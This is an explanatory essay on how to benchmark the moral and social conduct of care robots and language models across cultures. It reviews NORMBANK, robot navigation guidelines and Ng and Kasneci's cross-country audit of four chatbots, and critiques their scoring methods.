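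Another challenge is to decide which features of a situation matter morally, and whether the machine must notice them itself. A written dilemma already states the important facts, but a robot in a corridor has only camera images and sound, and must work out from them that privacy is at issue. Dennis and colleagues also want machines to give reasons, partly because people may accept that a machine chose competently even if they would have ranked the values differently. Some systems of rules don't easily provide such reasons. The rules of war, for example, forbid attacks on cultural heritage sites without necessarily deriving the ban from a more general value.

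The lack of a single correct answer is the biggest problem for a test that covers several cultures. Dennis and colleagues propose that a benchmark should accept a range of outcomes, and perhaps also score the quality of the machine's reasons. They leave open how to set the range, but every robot would pass if it were too wide. In the missed-dose example, telling only the nurse and telling the family might both fall within the range, while lying to the daughter would not.

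This problem affects only part of a test, however. Dennis and colleagues point out that many people care more about a machine's basic competence than its ability to solve dilemmas. They want to know, for example, whether it would leave its current task to stop a child from falling down the stairs. Scoring that item doesn't require a survey of forty countries.

Benchmark results can also go out of date quickly. A company may change a chatbot's training, safety rules or hidden instructions without renaming the chatbot, so a result from March may not describe the system that people use in May. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the date, version and settings of every test, and repeating the test to see how much the answers change.

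### Collections of norms and principles

*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) contains about 155,000 norms, each tied to a detailed situation. Ziems and colleagues gave workers a setting and a behaviour and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected, whereas most earlier collections started with a situation and asked how people should behave. For example, a customer in a café may drink coffee, but a barista at work may not. Conditions can also combine in ways that a program can't predict from each one separately. It is usually fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working.

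Researchers can turn such a collection into a test by hiding the labels and asking a model to supply them. Ziems and colleagues trained three small language models on the collection, and the best one chose the right label 75% of the time for combinations of setting and behaviour that it had not seen. This tests knowledge of context well, but it is less clear what kind of norm the labels represent. "Expected" covers both what duty requires, such as queueing for ice cream, and what people will very probably do, such as eating it. A model could therefore label every case correctly without distinguishing what is required from what is common.

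The workers could include a country among the conditions, but all of them were English speakers living in the United States. An entry about Cambodia may therefore record what an American believes about Cambodia. One worker, who probably knew the tradition, wrote that it is normal to honour one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and another marked it as unexpected. When Ziems and colleagues had other people check a sample of the entries, a majority of the checkers judged only about half of them fully correct. The researchers attribute such disagreements to differences in age, profession and worldview. They also ask users not to treat the norms as advice, and recommend that the people a norm affects be able to audit it.

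A robot also follows or breaks norms by the way it moves. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, list eight principles for robots that move among people: safety, comfort, legibility (moving so that others can tell where the robot is going), politeness, social competency, understanding others, proactivity and contextual appropriateness. Social competency means following norms for sharing space. There may be no reason to prefer either side of a corridor, but a robot that keeps left where everyone else keeps right will repeatedly get in the way.

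Contextual appropriateness determines how much weight each of the other principles gets. A robot that brings an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than one that delivers mail in the same hospital. The listed kinds of context include culture, the task, the shape of the space and the abilities of the people in it. Francis and colleagues ask researchers to describe the intended context in enough detail for others to see where a result applies. Without that description, a robot that scored well in a wide American corridor might be sold for use in narrow Japanese ones.

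The guidelines don't prescribe one test for all robots. Instruments can detect collisions, but Francis and colleagues think judging politeness often requires people's ratings. Those ratings depend on who gives them. Researchers at a symposium reported that newcomers to robots accepted fewer errors than robot researchers did, and that staff who looked after robots every day accepted the most. If this informal observation is right, a manufacturer that asks its own technicians to rate a care robot will get more favourable ratings than newcomers would give.

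### Whom should the robot help first?

Ng and Kasneci tested whether language models that might control social robots make different choices for different countries. They took three preferences from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars and wrote nine situations in which a robot can help only one side.

| | Care | Education | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many or few | Therapy for three residents with dementia, or for one | Tutoring for five failing students, or for two | Clearing a smoky hotel corridor for three wheelchair users, or for one |
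| Young or old | Calming a distressed child, or a grandparent | A respirator for a student in their twenties, or in their seventies | A benefits claim for an adult in their twenties, or in their sixties |
| Higher or lower status | Rehabilitation for a chief executive, or a homeless patient | A robotics kit for a prize-winning student, or an ordinary one | The last ticket for a celebrity, or an ordinary traveller |

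In each description, whoever the robot doesn't help will suffer serious harm, and the harm is comparable whichever person that is. For example, the child and the grandparent would each have a night of severe distress without the robot's help, and nobody else is available.

The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Ng and Kasneci paired four countries with languages: the United States with English, China with Chinese, Japan with Japanese and Mexico with Spanish. They also used four kinds of prompt, the first of which described only the situation. The second added the country and a statement that the robot's decisions should typically reflect local values. The third also included an instruction to reason step by step, and the fourth added examples of what people in that country tend to prefer. Each model answered each version 100 times, for a total of 9 ×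 4 × 4 × 4 × 100 = 57,600 decisions.

Ng and Kasneci ran the audit on four models in April 2025. Developers have released several generations since, so the results provide little evidence about the models a manufacturer would choose today. The models also only read a description and answered A or B, with no physical robot involved.

### Comparing two rankings

The Moral Machine scores can't serve directly as targets for a model's choices, because they only place countries relative to one another. In Japan, which scores 0.00 for sparing the larger group, being in that group still raised a character's chance of survival by 37 percentage points. Ng and Kasneci therefore compare only the order of the countries, using a statistic called Kendall's tau:

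τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Four countries make six pairs. If the model chooses the larger group equally often in both countries of a pair, the pair counts as tied and adds nothing to the top of the fraction. The table gives real scores for the four countries and invented choice rates for three models.

| | Country score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
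| United States | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Mexico | 0.53 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| China | 0.21 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Japan | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| τ | | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |

Model A ranks five of the six pairs of countries correctly and reverses the United States and Mexico, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67. Model B always helps the larger group, so all six of its pairs are tied and τ is 0, even though people in all four countries also favour the larger group on average. Model B can't reproduce a preference gradient because its choices don't differ between countries.

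Model C gets a perfect score even though it usually helps the smaller group, against the average preference in every country. Tau also ignores the size of a difference. If Model B chose the larger group 98 times out of 100 in Japan and every time elsewhere, its score would rise from 0 to 0.5, although a gap of two choices in 100 could easily be chance. With only four countries, a model that put them in random order would score 0.67 or more one time in six. The full audit pools 864 pairs, which reduces the effect of chance, but all of them come from the same nine situations.

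To catch cases like Model C, Ng and Kasneci also classify each country's result by whether its order is right, which side the model favours and how rigidly it does so.

### What the audit found

Over all 864 pairs, τ was 0.086, so the models put countries in the right order only slightly more often than in the wrong order. Mistral Large did best at 0.315, followed by Gemini at 0.069, GPT-4o at 0.009 and DeepSeek at −0.051. Ng and Kasneci list the tested version of DeepSeek R1 as "deepseek-chat", so there is some doubt about which DeepSeek model they used. In 52% of cases, a model gave the same answer all 100 times.

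The next table sorts the results by country. The "first side" is the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status.

| | United States | Mexico | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right order, favours the first side | 31% | 32% | 19% | 17% |
| Right order, favours the other side | 8% | 8% | 18% | 27% |
| No difference between countries | 28% | 28% | 31% | 26% |
| Wrong order, favours the first side | 16% | 11% | 28% | 24% |
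| Wrong or no order, favours the other side | 17% | 21% | 5% | 6% |

Ng and Kasneci conclude that the models were calibrated almost twice as well in the Western languages as in Chinese and Japanese. This is true only of the top row, where a model has the order right and favours the side that people in the country favour. If the right order is enough, the first two rows together give 39% for the United States, 40% for Mexico, 37% for China and 44% for Japan, and the gap disappears. The bottom row, which contains the failures Ng and Kasneci classify as most serious, is worse for the United States and Mexico.

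The top row is also harder to reach for a country with low scores, because the model has to choose the first side less often there than elsewhere, but still at least half the time. For a country with high scores, it can choose the first side every time, as long as it does so less often somewhere else. Most of the American and Mexican results in the top row were of this kind, with the model choosing the first side at least 96 times out of 100. The audit's weaker results in Chinese and Japanese may not mean that the models know less about China and Japan.

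The models adapted least to different countries when they had to weigh many people against few. Almost half of these results showed no difference between countries, and for GPT-4o the share was 83%. Across all the models, it was 23% for the dementia session, 53% for tutoring and 69% for the smoky hotel. Ng and Kasneci suggest that physical danger strengthens a tendency to save the most people, but each figure comes from only one situation, so some other detail of the hotel story could explain the higher share.

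In the situations about age, Mistral had the right order in 85% of its results, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and Gemini. Even within one country, whether the models put the younger or older person first depended on the situation. In Chinese, they nearly always calmed the child before the grandparent but usually processed the older adult's benefits claim before the younger one's. That could reflect a sensible distinction, since the older adult has a degenerative illness and the younger one is recovering from an accident.

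The strangest results involved social status. GPT-4o tended to treat the homeless patient before the chief executive but to rebook the celebrity before the ordinary traveller. In the American versions, DeepSeek chose the higher-status person 3% of the time on average, and Gemini did so 90% of the time. A traveller's chance of getting the last ticket could therefore depend on which company's model the station used.

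Naming the country in the prompt made no difference overall, with tau at about 0.05 either way. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models less rigid, but they often varied their choices in the wrong direction, which lowered tau to −0.08. The version with cultural examples raised tau to 0.32. It helped most with status and age, but for choices between many and few, the share of results in the right order fell from 46% to 25%.

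The gain from the examples is hard to interpret, because Ng and Kasneci wrote them to match the Moral Machine scores. Following such hints shows that a model can use information about a country, which is useful, but not that it already had the information. Ng and Kasneci argue that the gains were too uneven to come simply from prompting the model towards the right answer, but hints can also produce uneven gains.

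They also think the choice of model may matter more than the prompt, since Mistral did better than the others even with plain prompts. They give its score with plain prompts as 0.315, the same as its score over all prompts, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

Option A was always the larger group, the younger person or the person of higher status, so a model biased towards the letter A would have appeared to favour them. Ng and Kasneci tried to rule this out by lowering every choice rate by 5 or 10 percentage points, and tau hardly changed. But subtracting the same amount from every country's rate can barely affect the countries' order, and the check would miss a bias towards A that is stronger in English than in Japanese. Swapping the options in half of the runs would settle the question, but they leave this for later work. They also changed the country and the language together,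 so nobody can tell from the results which of the two a model was responding to.

### Objections to scoring morality

Ng and Kasneci say that their audit shows where models depart from human preferences but doesn't establish what robots should do, because a survey average is not a moral standard. Deployers and regulators would then decide whether to impose a universal rule, adapt to local preferences or require human oversight.

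Their classification is less neutral than this reply suggests, because it ranks results from best to worst. The worst category is for models that rigidly favour the other side without following the order of the countries. A hospital might want a robot that refused everywhere to put celebrities ahead of ordinary travellers, yet that robot would fall either into this category or among the results with no difference between countries. The audit can show that a model treats all countries alike, but deciding whether that is a fault requires a moral argument.

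It is also unclear why a robot's choices should vary when it faces the same situation 100 times. If most people in every country would help the group of three, a robot that always does so follows the majority everywhere. Ng and Kasneci answer that this rigidity does harm when repeated. Every evening, the robot would help the group instead of the resident who needs a session alone. This is a real problem, but random variation in a language model's answers is a poor solution. A rule that residents take turns would protect her better, and the staff could explain it to her.

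People may also have different priorities in a fatal car crash than in a care home. Someone who would spare a child rather than an old man might still think that a robot should calm her confused grandfather first. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge this risk. They argue that both settings force a choice about who comes first, and that their main test needs only the order of the countries to carry over, not the strength of the preferences. This means they assume less, but they admit that they can't verify even that. The order could change, for instance, if respect for the elderly affects everyday help in China more than choices about car crashes. The Moral Machine data also date from 2016 and 2017.

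Researchers could solve this directly by asking people in the four countries about the nine situations, though this would cost more than reusing old data. They would need about 1,500 people in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 60% would help the child first in one country and 55% in another. A smaller survey would still show whether the large differences between countries in answers about cars also appear in answers about care.

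A broader objection is that moral benchmarks measure only agreement with whichever group supplied the answers, not morality. MoralBench, one of the tests that Dennis and colleagues review, scores language models against statistics on how people answered moral questionnaires. If those people share a prejudice, the best score goes to a model whose answers reflect it.

The objection is correct about any benchmark that takes its answers from a survey and calls the result "ethics". Researchers can meet much of it by describing the score accurately. For a care robot, they could report how well it "predicts what residents of this home consider acceptable", which is useful to know, without implying that the robot does right. Other benchmark items need no survey. For example, an item can require that a robot never hits a resident, and give the moral reasons. The people who write such items still make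 moral choices, but they can publish those choices, which makes them easier to criticise than choices hidden in a survey average.

### What social psychology can supply

Social psychologists have long experience of measuring what groups think, which could first help benchmark designers choose whom to ask. A benchmark for a care home robot, like a survey of the home's norms, should collect answers from residents, relatives and staff. It should report each group's results separately, because an overall average can hide a rule that suits the staff but distresses the residents.

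Designers also need to keep the spread of answers instead of reducing it to one correct answer. In an invented example, 50 people in a home say what the robot may do when a child visiting for the evening and her grandfather are both upset. Each person can accept more than one option.

| What the robot does | People who find it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Calms the child first | 45 (90%) |
| Calms the grandfather first | 41 (82%) |
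| Calls a nurse and stays with whoever is nearer | 48 (96%) |
| Goes on collecting the cups | 2 (4%) |

If the researchers had asked only for the best option, the most common answer might have been calling the nurse, and a robot that calmed the grandfather would have failed even though most people accepted that choice. They could instead score the robot by the share of people who accept what it does, or pass any action accepted by more than, say, 75%. Either method bases Dennis and colleagues' range of acceptable outcomes on evidence and avoids rewarding a robot for choosing at random in proportion to people's answers. With the 75% pass mark, calming the child first would fail in a country where only 30% would accept it.

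The spread of answers can also reveal a split. If 52% of people accept an action and the others find it seriously wrong, no threshold makes the robot's choice safe. The test could then check whether the robot asks a person. Ng and Kasneci rule this out in their situations by specifying that nobody else can help. Forcing a choice is a good way to expose a model's priorities, but a robot in a care home can usually call a nurse.

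These scores suit local norms, but items from the fixed core, the requirements that a robot keeps in every community, need a different scoring rule. If staff tell a robot to lock a resident in her room as a punishment, refusing is right however many people in the home would accept the order. Researchers should report these items separately, because in a combined average, correct greetings could offset locking someone in.

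Some items would have to move from one list to the other. If fair access to treatment belongs to the fixed core, the choice between the chief executive and the homeless patient should be the same in all four countries, and a τ of 0, which counts as a failure in the audit, would be the desired result. The test would also have to offer the options of going by medical need or drawing lots, since either might be the preferred answer.

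Finally, a test score is useful only if it predicts what a robot does among people. Psychologists use the term ecological validity for whether laboratory results hold in the real world, and construct validity for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test of robot ethics can lack both. For example, a robot might answer a written question about privacy correctly because the question mentions privacy, then miss the same issue in a noisy dining room.

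Researchers could test a robot by presenting the same situations in writing, on video and in a mock-up of a home with actors as residents. Suppose the robot behaves acceptably in 19 of 20 written situations but in only 12 of the 20 staged ones. If engineers find from its records that it failed to notice the neighbours at the table in most of the other eight, they should work on its perception, because teaching it more norms would not help. Repeating the comparison in another country would show whether the gap is larger there, for example because the robot reads faces or tones of voice less well. Residents from each country could watch recordings and rate the robot without knowing its score on the written situations.

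Actors won't produce every problem that real residents do. Francis and colleagues recommend a cycle in which researchers observe robots in use, identify problems that are frequent or dangerous, reproduce them in the laboratory and build benchmarks from them. In a care home, researchers might find from the robot's log that relatives often phone at night, when no nurse is at the desk, to ask about tablets. If the benchmark contains only conversations at lunch and in the corridor, the researchers should add these night calls to the next version.
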